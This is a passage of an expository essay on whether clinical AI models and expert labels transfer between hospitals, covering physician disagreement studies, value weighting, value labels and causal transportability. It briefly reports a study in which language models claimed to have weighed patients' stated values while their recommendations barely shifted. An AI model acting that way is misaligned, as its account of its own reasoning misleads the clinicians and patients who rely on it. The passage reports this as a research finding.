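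Part of that gain may come from the scoring. C2 and C4, two of the three consultants the paper singles out as highly learnable, were the two whose models correctly identified the most discharges, so the selective vote probably favoured people who used the extreme ratings. With the more forgiving cut-offs, which counted middling ratings as predictions of discharge, the selective vote was only slightly better than the full one. The correlation between a consultant's score at home and abroad was 0.51 in the first test but −0.51 with these cut-offs. Neither correlation is precise with only 11 consultants, but they give little reason to trust learnability as a guide to whose judgment will transfer to another site.

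Consultants who follow simple rules also score higher on learnability. A consultant who rated patients on heart rate alone would score very well, while one who carefully weighed all six readings might score badly because 60 cases are too few for a model to learn from. High learnability does not produce agreement either. The models of C2 and C8, both highly learnable, had a kappa of only 0.27 with each other. C8 had given the most severe rating to one of the 60 patients, compared with six for C2, so C8's model had only one example of a severely unstable patient. Some of its disagreement with the other models must come from that. Because no consultant rated the same case twice, the study cannot show how much of the remaining disagreement was carelessness and how much was considered opinion.

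### Fifty dilemmas without an agreed answer

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, studied questions that may have no right answer, unlike the question of how ill a patient is, which has one at least in principle. Their instrument, ValuePrism, consists of 50 written dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or letting the patient leave. Each recommendation is tagged as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or being neutral towards (0) each of four values: autonomy, beneficence (the patient's good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice.

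For each value v in case i, Δᵢᵥ is the first recommendation's tag minus the second's. If pᵢ is the share of decisions for the first recommendation, the method fits weights w so that

ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = w_A Δᵢ_A + w_B Δᵢ_B + w_N Δᵢ_N + w_J Δᵢ_J

Suppose the 88-year-old woman had asked to stay out of intensive care. Admission would promote beneficence and violate autonomy, while the ward would promote autonomy and be neutral on everything else. Admission minus the ward is therefore +1 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy. For a group of doctors with weights of 0.4 for beneficence and 0.5 for autonomy, the log-odds of admission would be 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, so about 35% of them would admit her. The method then converts the weights into shares that add up to 1 by dividing exp(wᵥ/T) by the sum of the same expression over all four values. The researchers chose the constant T by testing the method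 on simulated decision-makers whose priorities they knew.

Twenty-five US physicians answered all 50 cases. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.244, and in 24 cases neither recommendation got more than 70% of their votes. In the typical case, they split roughly 18 to 7. As a group, they put the most weight on autonomy, at 43.7%.

Chandak and colleagues also gave each case ten times to 12 language models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced. Eleven of the 12 gave the same answer all ten times on the typical case. The models' answers varied no more on cases that divided the physicians than on the others, even though their written explanations usually mentioned values on both sides. If Hospital A used such a model to label records, an 18–7 split among doctors would become a unanimous label, and a very high kappa between repeated runs would not show that the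 doctors agreed.

The weights are uncertain. When other physicians redid the tags, pairs of them agreed 59% of the time. With the new tags, the top-ranked value stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models, and the full ranking stayed the same for only 2. The new tags had much less effect on which models were closest to the physicians, so the method is better at comparing decision-makers than at identifying any one decision-maker's priorities. Only 11 of the 25 individual physicians had weights that were statistically distinguishable from equal weights.

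The panel was a convenience sample recruited mainly through American academic hospitals, so it cannot show whether doctors in other countries would choose differently. Nor can the analysis show whether American hospitals differ from one another, because it does not group the physicians by hospital. The researchers selected the cases for being dilemmas, so 0.244 does not estimate how often doctors disagree in ordinary practice. The figure is close to Glasgow's 0.255 only by coincidence, since it describes people choosing between two options and Glasgow's describes models choosing among five.

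### Slips, values and opinions formed on the spot

Each of the 25 physicians answered each dilemma once. If two physicians disagreed, they might hold different values, or one of them might have answered differently the following week. The only direct way to distinguish these explanations is to ask the same physicians the same dilemmas again.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) shows how much can be learned about disagreement without repeated judgments. It analysed 60,896 judgments in which 186 physicians decided whether a chatbot's answer to a health question met a written criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, the criterion explained 15.8%, and neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

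Borgohain and Mariathas use terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors. Level noise, which corresponds to the 2.4%, means that some people are stricter than others overall. Pattern noise means that a person is stricter than colleagues about certain cases, and occasion noise means that the same person's judgments vary from day to day. The 81.8% combines pattern and occasion noise without separating them. A specialist who is always reluctant to admit the very old would add to pattern noise, but that reluctance may be a considered value rather than an error, as the word "noise" implies.

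Studies of laypeople have measured how much a person's answers vary from day to day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Six pairs of patients recurred across sessions in a different order. In the larger study, the 52 participants analysed gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time for pairs on which nearly everybody agreed, but only 86% to 88% of the time for controversial pairs. They took longer over answers that differed from their usual one, so haste was not the cause. Answers changed mostly when a participant's own priorities gave the two patients similar scores.

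These rates limit how often people can agree. A specialist who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give the same answer on two separate occasions only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Two specialists with exactly the same leanings would agree no more often on such a case.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session of 60 comparisons. On average, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of new comparisons. Two models of an artificial participant who applied one fixed rule without error agreed on 89%, and they disagreed on the other 11% only because they had so few examples to learn from. This is relevant to the Glasgow models, because each of them also learned from 60 cases and had to predict five ratings instead of two choices.

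Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. Depending on the comparison, answers changed 6% to 20% of the time. Some participants seemed to consider fewer facts as the sessions went on, while others varied without any clear direction. The researchers argue that a model should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but a record of choices does not show which is which. None of this work tested doctors, and specialists who make such decisions every week may be more consistent than people taking an online survey, although they also face more close calls.

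Some answers may not express an opinion at all, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* about the ratings that developers use to train chatbots. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no view on, or formed a view on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. One rater in their data scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to one request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a differently worded one. When the same rater scored two similar items, the scores were at least 15 points apart for 20% of pairs in one dataset and 36% in another.

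Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater had scored identical material inconsistently, and attributed 57% to having no opinion, 32% to an opinion constructed on the spot, 9% to mistakes in doing the task and 2% to a real but unsettled preference. These percentages cover only the inconsistent answers. The researchers also relied on the content to sort the cases, so an inconsistent score for a greeting counted as having no opinion more or less by definition. The raters were not medical experts, and a specialist surely has an opinion about a patient in septic shock. The same specialist may not have one about a rare combination of illnesses, but a form with only two options will still record an answer.

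Hospital A could check this by having its specialists relabel about 100 patients a few weeks later, in a new order. If a specialist matches her own earlier verdicts 82% of the time and her colleagues' 80% of the time, most of the disagreement is day-to-day variation. If she matches her own 97% of the time and theirs still 80%, the specialists hold stable but different positions, and asking them for a probability with each verdict would help separate differences in belief from differences in values.

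If an expert wavers on a patient, the case may be a close call or she may have no view. Changing the case could show which. Making the patient clearly frailer should tip a close call in a predictable direction, but an expert with no view will probably keep wavering.

Asking two specialists the same question again will not reveal that they understood it differently, because each can be consistent. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) had two oncologists label 50 cancer cases. One matched the reference labels in all 50 and the other in 34, for a kappa of 0.553. Twelve of the 16 disagreements fell into three patterns, the most common of which was missing clinical information. The paper suggests that one oncologist may have applied the written definitions strictly while the other went by preferred clinical practice. At Hospital A, "admit" might mean "should go to intensive care" to one specialist and "would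 get a bed tonight" to another, so the hospital would have to ask them what they meant.

### When to average, model or keep disagreement

Some disagreement is best removed before counting votes. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a case lacked context or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. The effect accounts for only about 3% of the variation, but filling in a record or defining "admit" properly costs less than recruiting more specialists.

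Random slips should be averaged out. If three specialists each click the wrong box for 10% of patients, independently of one another, a majority vote is wrong for only 2.8%. This requires three labels per patient instead of one, and it depends on the errors being independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that averaging does not remove a shift that affects raters in the same direction, such as one caused by stressful working conditions. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and have no data yet. A department might, for example, become more cautious after a lawsuit. Every specialist would then admit more patients, and agreement among them might even rise.

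More elaborate methods also miss errors that all the raters share. The Dawid–Skene model estimates each rater's error rate from the pattern of agreement and gives more weight to the reliable ones, which improves on a plain vote when some raters are careless. But *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* shows that labels alone cannot distinguish a shared error from a correct consensus. When the four systems all answered "no", the model estimated the probability that they were wrong at less than 1 in 10,000, and this estimate would have been the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

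When experts disagree because their values differ, a majority vote hides the disagreement. Suppose five of A's specialists admit patients whose risk is above 0.10 and four admit only those above 0.30. The majority label is "admit" for every patient above 0.10, so a model trained on it contains no information about the 0.30 threshold, which is the one Hospital B uses. If A kept all nine votes, B could recover its threshold from the split votes, as in the earlier example of four specialists.

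A majority vote is simple to explain and limits the influence of any one eccentric specialist. It also gives a clinician on a night shift a single answer, which is more useful than hearing that five of nine specialists would admit the patient. Hospital A can still take a vote later if it has kept the individual labels, which cannot be recovered from the result of a vote.

Another option is to model each specialist separately. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research in which models that preserved individual raters' perspectives did better than a majority vote on subjective tasks. They also cite "jury learning", which keeps dissenting raters' views in the model. Hospital B could then see what A's stricter specialists would do. This makes sense only for specialists who are consistent over time, since otherwise judgments from a bad week will look like a settled approach. It also takes many labels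 from each person, as Glasgow shows, and named doctors may not want a colleague elsewhere to query a copy of their judgment.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding answers that have no opinion behind them, or giving them less weight, because such answers carry no information about what anybody values. When they removed the least consistent raters from one dataset, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent raters had given harm ratings about 13 points higher out of 100. They may have paid closer attention, but a rater who scores nearly everything at 95 or above will also look consistent, because scores in that range can't differ by 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that whether filtering produces better models is still an open question.

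Filtering by consistency would also remove many of the hardest patients from Hospital A's data, and the model would then give confident scores to similar patients at B. A could instead keep those records and mark them as cases on which its specialists have no settled view, so that B's doctors know to decide them for themselves.

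## Choosing whose norm the model should follow

Hospital B could now run A's model on its own patients and count how often the model is right, but nobody has settled what "right" means. Suppose 100 patients arrive at B. Forty have a risk of needing intensive care below 0.10, thirty have a risk of about 0.20 and thirty have a risk above 0.30. A's model has learned A's threshold of 0.10, so it admits 60 of them. A's specialists would agree with all 100 of its decisions, while B's doctors, whose threshold is 0.30, would agree with 70.

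Patient outcomes alone cannot show whether the model has done well, because the two hospitals weigh those outcomes differently. Of the 30 patients they disagree about, roughly six will need intensive care and 24 will not. By Hospital A's 9-to-1 weighting of needed against needless admissions, admitting all 30 brings a benefit of 6 × 9 = 54 and a harm of 24 × 1 = 24, so the model has done well. By Hospital B's 7-to-3 weighting, the same admissions bring a benefit of 42 and a harm of 72, so the model has done badly. A claim that a model "transfers" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which standard the model has to meet.

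### Five standards of success

The model's norm could be based on at least five things: the judgments of the source site's experts, the judgments of the target site's experts, a guideline that both sites accept, patient outcomes, and each patient's preferences.

Yu and colleagues describe two boys whose cases show how these standards can diverge. One is 8 years old and shorter than about 97% of boys his age. His growth hormone level peaks below 2 after stimulation, and he has a rare mutation in the gene for the hormone. They consider treating him uncontroversial. The other is the 14-year-old from earlier, whose level peaks at 8. He is at the 10th percentile for height and has no known mutation or delay in bone maturation.

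Imagine a model trained on the labels of American specialists who treat any short boy whose level peaks below 10. A hospital in a country with a cut-off of 7 tries the model, and it recommends growth hormone for both boys.

| Standard | 8-year-old, peak below 2 | 14-year-old, peak of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Source experts' verdict | succeeds | succeeds |
| Local experts' verdict | succeeds | fails, because 8 is normal there |
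| Shared guideline | succeeds under either cut-off | no answer, because the countries use different cut-offs |
| Patient outcomes | succeeds if he grows as expected | depends on whether he gains height and whether 2 cm counts as a benefit |
| Patient's preferences | succeeds if he and his parents want treatment | succeeds if he thinks 2 cm is worth two years of daily injections |

If the hospital tested the model only on patients like the 8-year-old, the model would do well by every standard, and the hospital would never notice that it had to choose one. The choice matters for patients like the 14-year-old, and doctors are also most likely to want advice about these patients.

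Guidelines depend on the judgment of the people who write them, and they can change. Yu and colleagues give the example of a standard equation for kidney function, which helps decide who is eligible for a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting it according to whether the patient was Black. The adjustment made the estimates more accurate, but hospitals began to challenge it in 2020, partly because it could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant. A national task force then recommended a new equation without race. A model that followed the 2019 guideline perfectly would fail a test against the current one, although kidney biology has not changed.

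The case for following the patient's own preferences is strong, since the boy is the one who gets the injections. But finding out what each patient wants takes time. Yu and colleagues note that researchers therefore often survey a sample of the population, and an individual's values may differ from the group's.

Yu and colleagues add the insurer and the drug company to these five parties. They gave the 14-year-old's case to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and told it to respond as his doctor, his insurer or his parents. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) describes a similar demonstration, in which GPT-4 recommended treatment as a hormone specialist and gave a scientific rationale for refusing it as an insurance representative.

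The right standard depends partly on why a hospital wants the model. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, distinguish economic delegation, which aims to do the same work with fewer resources, from strategic delegation, which aims to do it better. If B only wants to save its doctors' time, agreement with those doctors is a reasonable test. If B wants better decisions than its doctors now make, the model has to disagree with them sometimes, and B needs another way to tell whether the disagreements are improvements.

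### The argument for local norms

Many doctors at B would probably say that a model used at B should judge as they do. They could argue that they are responsible for B's patients, have to work with the beds and drugs B has, and know what people in the area want.

If an admission goes badly, B's doctors have to explain it to the family and perhaps to a court, and it won't help much to say that specialists in another city would have done the same. This accountability is a good reason for B to have the last word on which norm its model follows. It is a weaker reason to keep B's current norm, because a doctor who answers for a decision may well want advice from somebody who sees things differently. B's doctors would also be just as accountable if B adopted A's threshold after proper discussion.

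Local resources are a better reason, though a narrower one. Healthcare Innovation's *Why Value Alignment Is Becoming Healthcare AI’s Defining Issue* reports a speaker's example of a therapy that guidelines recommend but patients cannot get. Recommending it does not help those patients, however good the evidence. But B can give the model the number of free beds or a list of available drugs instead of training it to imitate verdicts that its doctors reached under shortage. In the French study described earlier, doctors called more patients "too sick to benefit" where beds were scarce. A model that had learned this pattern at B might keep refusing such patients after B had opened ten more beds.

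The appeal to local patients' values is the weakest of the three, because it assumes that local practice follows those values. Chandak and colleagues cite Cutler and colleagues (2019), who found that doctors' beliefs about appropriate treatment predicted regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences did. Spending is a rough measure, and the finding may not hold for admissions of the very old. B's doctors think that local families tend not to want intensive care for their oldest relatives, but they could ask the families. If a quarter of the families did want it, B's norm would serve those families worse than A's.

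### When local custom is worse care

The main objection to following local norms is that a local custom may be bad medicine. John Wennberg, an American physician and researcher, found in Vermont around 1970 that surgeons in some areas removed children's tonsils far more often than those in neighbouring areas, although the children seemed no sicker. He later called such differences unwarranted variation, meaning variation that illness, medical evidence and patients' preferences do not explain. When Wennberg's team showed Vermont doctors their own figures, the doctors reviewed their practice and tonsillectomies fell sharply. The doctors would presumably have defended the high rates if they had reflected a considered local norm.

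Emergency departments around Paris differed widely in ways that the patients' illness and frailty did not explain, and some of these differences could be of this kind. But the study did not establish what the patients wanted, so some of the variation may have been justified.

Wennberg's work does not show that B should copy A, however, because a difference between two places does not show which of them is wrong. A's prestige is not evidence either way. Wennberg also described "supply-sensitive" care, which doctors provide more of where there is more capacity, often without clear evidence that patients do better. Hospital A has plenty of intensive care beds, so its low threshold may be the unwarranted custom.

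The same worry applies to any model that learns from what doctors did. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, an article about a proposal by Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues (2026) in NEJM AI, notes that health records reflect financial incentives, work pressure and an incomplete understanding of what patients wanted. A larger set of records from the same hospitals would have the same faults.

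### A different answer for each part of the label

B can accept or reject individual parts of A's judgments and its own, because a label combines beliefs, constraints and values. B could use evidence to decide between the hospitals' beliefs about risk, take the constraints from local facts, and choose the values itself, provided it did so legitimately. Roughly, a choice is legitimate if the people responsible make it knowingly, give reasons that patients can challenge, and would reconsider it if those reasons proved unsound, so a habit does not qualify even if everyone at B shares it.

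For example, B's doctors are reluctant to admit very old patients. If they think such patients rarely benefit, they can check this against the outcomes of similar patients at both hospitals. If they are protecting the last free bed, the model can use the number of free beds as an input. If they are respecting families' wishes, they can ask each patient's family instead of relying on the patient's age. Any remaining reluctance is probably habit, which B has no good reason to build into a model.

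This seems to me the best approach available, but it fails in several cases. Most obviously, if the specialists recorded only "admit" or "ward", nobody can separate the verdict into its parts afterwards, as the earlier example of overestimated risks showed.

Evidence alone also cannot settle the beliefs, because somebody has to choose what to measure, and that choice depends on values. IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked treatments by disease-free survival, which measures how long or how often patients live without their cancer. Di Nucci and colleagues point out that this is not always the goal, which is why palliative care exists. They argue that once a company builds such a measure into its product, a contested value becomes the default, and that companies may favour a measure because it is easy to compute. The cut-offs for growth hormone have the same problem, because setting them depends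 partly on how bad it is to miss a boy who needs treatment compared with treating one who does not.

Sometimes there is hardly any evidence to follow. Di Nucci and colleagues note that for many cancer patients, no trial has tested the options on people similar enough to predict the result with much confidence, which is partly why experts disagree and partly why IBM trained Watson on experts' recommendations. In such cases, following the evidence means following someone's interpretation of it, so B still has to choose between experts.

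Constraints are also partly the result of choices. B has few beds because somebody decided how many to pay for. Tonight's recommendation can reasonably treat that number as fixed, but a hospital that always does so may never learn how many patients it would have admitted with more beds. One remedy is to run the model twice, once with the real number of beds and once with unlimited beds, and record the difference.

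Finally, B's doctors, managers and patients may disagree, so B may not have one set of values to choose. Yu and colleagues warn that competing parties' utilities are fundamentally incompatible and that every voting procedure for combining preferences has limitations. A fair process can give B a threshold that people accept, but that threshold won't be right for every patient, which is a reason to leave room for the individual patient's wishes after the hospital has chosen a norm.

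### McDougall and Di Nucci on patients' values

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued that a system should take patients' values into account before it ranks treatments. Watson for Oncology ranked treatments by the same measure of success for every patient. Doctors could still ask what a patient wanted, but only in response to Watson's ranking, which McDougall considered a step backward for patient autonomy. McDougall also feared that doctors and patients would mistake the top option for the correct answer and overlook the value judgment behind it. As a remedy, McDougall proposed "value-flexible" design, in which a system ranks options differently for patients with different goals. For example, a patient who cares most about avoiding months of side effects would see a different list from one who wants to live as long as possible.

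Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, raised three objections to McDougall's argument. First, Watson is machine learning, and calling it "AI" makes it sound more threatening than it is. Second, machine learning is well suited to giving personal advice, probably better suited than an overworked oncologist, so McDougall should not judge the technology by one version of one product. Third, Watson only advises, while the doctor and patient decide. Di Nucci argued that respect for autonomy requires involving patients in the decision, but not in producing the evidence-based advice. He also worried that including the patient's point of view might make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical.

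In the rejoinder *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) denied that the argument was a technological doomsday story and said that systems like Watson bring both risks and opportunities for shared decision-making.

The point about the word "AI" does not affect McDougall's complaint, which is about how the list is ranked. The point about personal advice is almost a concession, because McDougall objected to a system that could take account of patients' values but does not. The distinction between advice and decisions is more serious, but a ranked list influences the decision even if nobody has to follow it. Di Nucci correctly replies that human doctors' advice has always carried this risk too, but a patient can ask a doctor for the reasons behind a ranking.

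Di Nucci's strongest argument is about opacity. If a system mixes survival rates with a guess about what the patient wants, the doctor can't tell which of them moved a treatment up the list. But a ranking by disease-free survival is not purely medical either, as Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela more or less accept in a later chapter. A system could avoid both problems by showing the expected survival and side effects of each option separately, then ranking the options by weights the patient can see and change.

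Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest testing this by measuring value-congruence, or how well patients' choices fit what matters to them, with and without a system like Watson. Researchers use the same measure to study decision aids, such as leaflets that help patients compare treatments.

A system can also say it has considered a patient's values while barely changing its recommendation. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four language models two cases based on notes about American Medicaid patients and added statements of the patient's values, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The models said every time that they had taken these values into account, but the aggressiveness ratings they gave their own recommendations shifted by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4. In conditions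 with an expected direction, the ratings moved that way 62.5% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Telling one model to list the patient's values before reasoning made its recommendations shift slightly less. This was a small pilot, and nobody knows how far the ratings should have moved, since one treatment may be clearly best whatever the patient prefers. It does show that B should check whether the recommendation changes, even when the explanation mentions the patient's wishes.

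### One model in many places

Isaac Kohane, a Harvard researcher who edits NEJM AI and co-wrote the growth hormone paper, thinks developers can and should tune models to local laws, norms and circumstances. Harvard Magazine reports that he said this when an audience member asked whether ethical codes would have to vary by ZIP code. His Human Values Project is testing how closely models match the decisions of different communities.

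The alternative is that one model spreads the same priorities everywhere, which Chandak and colleagues call a deployment monoculture. The 12 language models they tested differed from one another about as much as their 25 physicians did, and eight of the 12 had priorities within the physicians' normal range. The other four gave autonomy only 6% to 13% of the total weight, less than a third of what the physicians as a group gave it. But variety among models does not help a patient whose hospital has bought only one. A patient there who seeks a second opinion may get the same model's advice from both doctors.

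The effect may be worst at hospitals with the fewest experts. Di Nucci and colleagues warn of "medical colonialism" if poorer health systems are pressured to accept a system trained at one rich centre, because they may lack the specialists to notice where its advice does not suit their patients. Such hospitals may also have the most to gain from outside expertise, so this risk is a reason to help them test a model but not necessarily to withhold it.

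Choosing a supplier is also partly a choice of values. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether to go ahead with a proposed action in each of 60 short ethical dilemmas. Pairs of models gave the same answer 79% of the time (kappa 0.55). Llama-3-8B, a small and old model, approved only 17% of the proposals, while the other four approved 39% to 44%, though not necessarily the same ones.

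Tuning a model to a community could make an unwarranted local custom harder to change and impose the majority's preferences on everyone in the same ZIP code. The people tuning the model may not be the community's doctors or patients. Kohane estimates that a 3% fall in the rate at which insurers approve care could redirect billions of dollars, so an insurer has a strong motive to tune a model to its own norm and call the result local.

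### Labels that disclose a model's values

Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues propose that clinical AI tools carry a "Values In the Model" label, similar to a nutrition label. One of their examples is a 60-year-old man with back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that charges for each service recommends an MRI, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and physical therapy. Doctors could defend either recommendation, so a doctor who sees only one would have no reason to suspect a financial motive.

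*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* proposes basing the labels on a large library of cases in which values conflict. Clinicians, patients, insurers and others would say what they would do in each case, and each system would be run on the same cases. A label could then show that a system usually sides with most insurers and against most patients, or that it leans towards aggressive treatment. It would cover choices about money and resources as well as choices for the individual patient. Developers would have to add whether they had deliberately trained the system to favour, say, more procedures.

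A label that records only whether a system sided with "most clinicians" can hide how evenly they split, so it should give the percentages. In another of the proposal's cases, a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses food supplements. Of the clinicians asked, 53% put preventing imminent harm first, which favours feeding her by tube against her will, and 47% put her autonomy first.

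Basu offers the first data intended for such labels. When no patient preference was stated, GPT-5.2 rated the aggressiveness of its own recommendations at 3.5 out of 5 on average, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro each rated theirs at 2.0. GPT-5.2's rating was 4.0 on the heart case but 3.0 on the cancer case, so Basu concludes that a label needs separate figures for each area of medicine. However, there was only one case per area, so the difference could also come from the particular patients.

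With a label, Hospital B would know that A's model leans towards admission before B had labelled any of its own patients. But the label could go out of date quickly. Developers may train new models on the published test cases, so the library of cases would have to be replaced regularly. GPT-4 could argue for or against growth hormone depending on the role it was given, so a label for a language model would have to describe the system as the hospital had set it up, including its instructions to the model. Somebody would have to repeat the tests whenever those instructions changed.

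## Deciding whether the judgments can be carried over

Suppose Hospital B wants its model to judge cases as B's own doctors would. It has records and labels from Hospital A, but only records for its own patients. Pearl and Bareinboim's theory of transportability can show, before anyone at B labels a case, whether these data are enough to determine how B's doctors would judge. The answer depends on which differences between the two hospitals B is prepared to rule out.

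### Causal diagrams and selection nodes

A causal diagram shows each variable as a point, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the Los Angeles trial example, one arrow runs from the treatment to recovery and another from age to recovery, because older people may respond differently. Missing arrows also matter, because leaving out an arrow from eye colour to recovery, for instance, means assuming that eye colour has no direct effect on recovery.

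To compare Los Angeles with New York, the researcher adds selection nodes, which Pearl and Bareinboim draw as squares. Each node points to a variable whose causes might work differently in the two cities. New Yorkers are older, so a node points to age. A researcher who leaves recovery without a node assumes that people of the same age respond to the treatment alike in both cities. A researcher who knows nothing about how the cities are alike must put a node on every variable, and *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) notes that this would make it impossible to carry any information from one city to the other.

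A quantity is transportable if every causal model that fits both the diagram and the available data gives the same value for it at the target. Finding two such models that give different values is enough to show that the quantity is not transportable.

Suppose half the people in the trial are under 60, and the treatment cures 80% of them and 30% of the older half, or 55% overall. In New York, 70% of people are 60 or over. If the cities differ only in age, then

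P*(recovery | do(treat)) = Σ P(recovery | do(treat), age) × P*(age),

where the sum runs over the age groups. The star marks a quantity in the target city, and "do(treat)" means that researchers assign the treatment, as in a trial, and do not leave the choice to patients or doctors. New York's expected cure rate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. Pearl and Bareinboim call this kind of equation a transport formula.

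The formula is valid here because age is S-admissible. A set of measured variables is S-admissible if, once we know their values, also knowing which city a treated person lives in doesn't help us predict the outcome. To check this on the diagram, the researcher first deletes any arrows into the treatment, because in a trial only the researchers' assignment determines who gets it. The set must then block every path from a selection node to the outcome.

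Holding a variable fixed usually blocks the paths that run through it. For instance, comparing people of the same age blocks the path from the city through age to recovery. But if two arrows on a path point into the variable, holding it fixed opens the path. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with two independent coin tosses. Once somebody reports that at least one coin landed tails, we can infer that the second landed tails if we learn that the first landed heads.

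This exception can invalidate a transfer that looks safe. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* discusses a randomised study in the Indian cities of Vadodara and Mumbai, which gave schools an extra teacher for children who had fallen behind. Language scores improved less in Mumbai, where families were richer and children already read better. If the cities differ only in family income, a researcher can predict Mumbai's results by reweighting Vadodara's at each income level. But if something unmeasured, such as parents' schooling, affects both income and children's scores, the causal diagram has arrows from both the city and parents' schooling to income. Families with the same income may then have different amounts of schooling in the two cities, so the results at each income level no longer carry over and the reweighting formula is wrong.

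### When the same data call for different formulas

The right formula depends on why two places differ, and the data may not show why. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers recorded how well each person spoke the language but not the person's age. Language skill is correlated with age but has no effect on the treatment or on recovery.

Suppose half the people in Los Angeles score high on a language test, and the treatment cures 40% of the high scorers and 70% of the low scorers. In New York, 62% of people score high. At least three explanations fit these figures.

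| Why more New Yorkers score high | What to do with the Los Angeles results | New York's cure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Skill itself affects recovery, and New Yorkers have more of it | Reweight them by New York's scores | 0.51 |
| New Yorkers are no older but learn the language earlier | Use them unchanged | 0.55 |
| New Yorkers are older | Nothing, without data on age | 0.45 |

The last figure relies on 70% of New Yorkers being 60 or over, and on a fifth of younger people and four-fifths of older people scoring high in both cities. Nobody in the example recorded these facts. Reweighting by language score would give 0.51 in all three cases, which is wrong in two of them. Testing more people's language would not help, because the scores would be the same under all three explanations. *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2011) therefore describes transportability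 as "a causal, not statistical notion".

### Applying the theory to experts' labels

B wants to know the chance that its doctors would write "admit" on a given record. This is a simpler question than one about the effect of a treatment, because nobody assigns a treatment. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, already draw covariate shift as a selection diagram for a prediction problem, with a node on the recorded facts and none on the label. Treating the label as a verdict that an institution's norm helps to produce is a small extension of Pearl and Bareinboim's theory.

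In B's diagram, arrows run into the label from the recorded facts and from the hospital's unrecorded norm. B's patients are sicker than A's, so a selection node points at the facts. A second selection node points at the label if B's norm might differ from A's.

Suppose first that B is sure the norms are the same. Its transport formula is

P*(admit) = Σ P(admit | case type) × P*(case type).

If 70% of A's patients are less severe cases and 30% are more severe, and A's specialists admit 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, they admit 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38 of all patients. If 40% of B's patients are less severe and 60% are more severe, the same admission rates give 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56, which is the share B should expect its doctors to admit. Real records contain too many facts to sort patients into two groups, but inverse-odds weighting makes the same adjustment patient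 by patient.

Now suppose B's norm may differ, so a node also points at the label. The table adds a possible set of verdicts by B's doctors.

| | Less severe cases | More severe cases | Share of all patients admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 70% of patients, admits 20% of them | 30% of patients, admits 80% of them | 0.38 |
| Hospital B with A's norm | 40% of patients, admits 20% of them | 60% of patients, admits 80% of them | 0.56 |
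| Hospital B with its own norm | 40% of patients, admits 10% of them | 60% of patients, admits 50% of them | 0.34 |

The last two rows are models that both fit the diagram and all the data, since A's records and labels and B's case records are the same in each. But they give different values for the share of patients B's doctors would admit, so that share is not transportable. More labels from A or more case records from B would not change this. B knows whom it admitted in the past, but it has so few beds that those admissions don't show whom its doctors thought should go to intensive care.

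Overall rates can also mislead. A admits 38% of its patients and B's doctors would admit 34% of theirs, but B is much stricter with both groups. The overall rates are close because B has a larger share of severe cases. If B learned only its overall rate of 34%, it could tell that the norms differ, because a shared norm would give 56%, but it could not tell for which patients they differ. Rates of 10% and 50% for the two groups give 34% overall, but so do rates of 25% and 40%.

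Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, reach the same conclusion by asking how quickly a model can learn. If the rule that produces the label may differ at the target, source data do not help, and the guaranteed error shrinks only as the number of target labels grows. If the rule is the same, and the researcher knows which facts it uses at each site, source labels also help, and the model may need none from the target. The first result allows the target's rule to be anything. B's doctors learned much the same medicine as A's, so A's labels probably contain some guidance for B, but using it requires a further assumption about how far the norms can differ.

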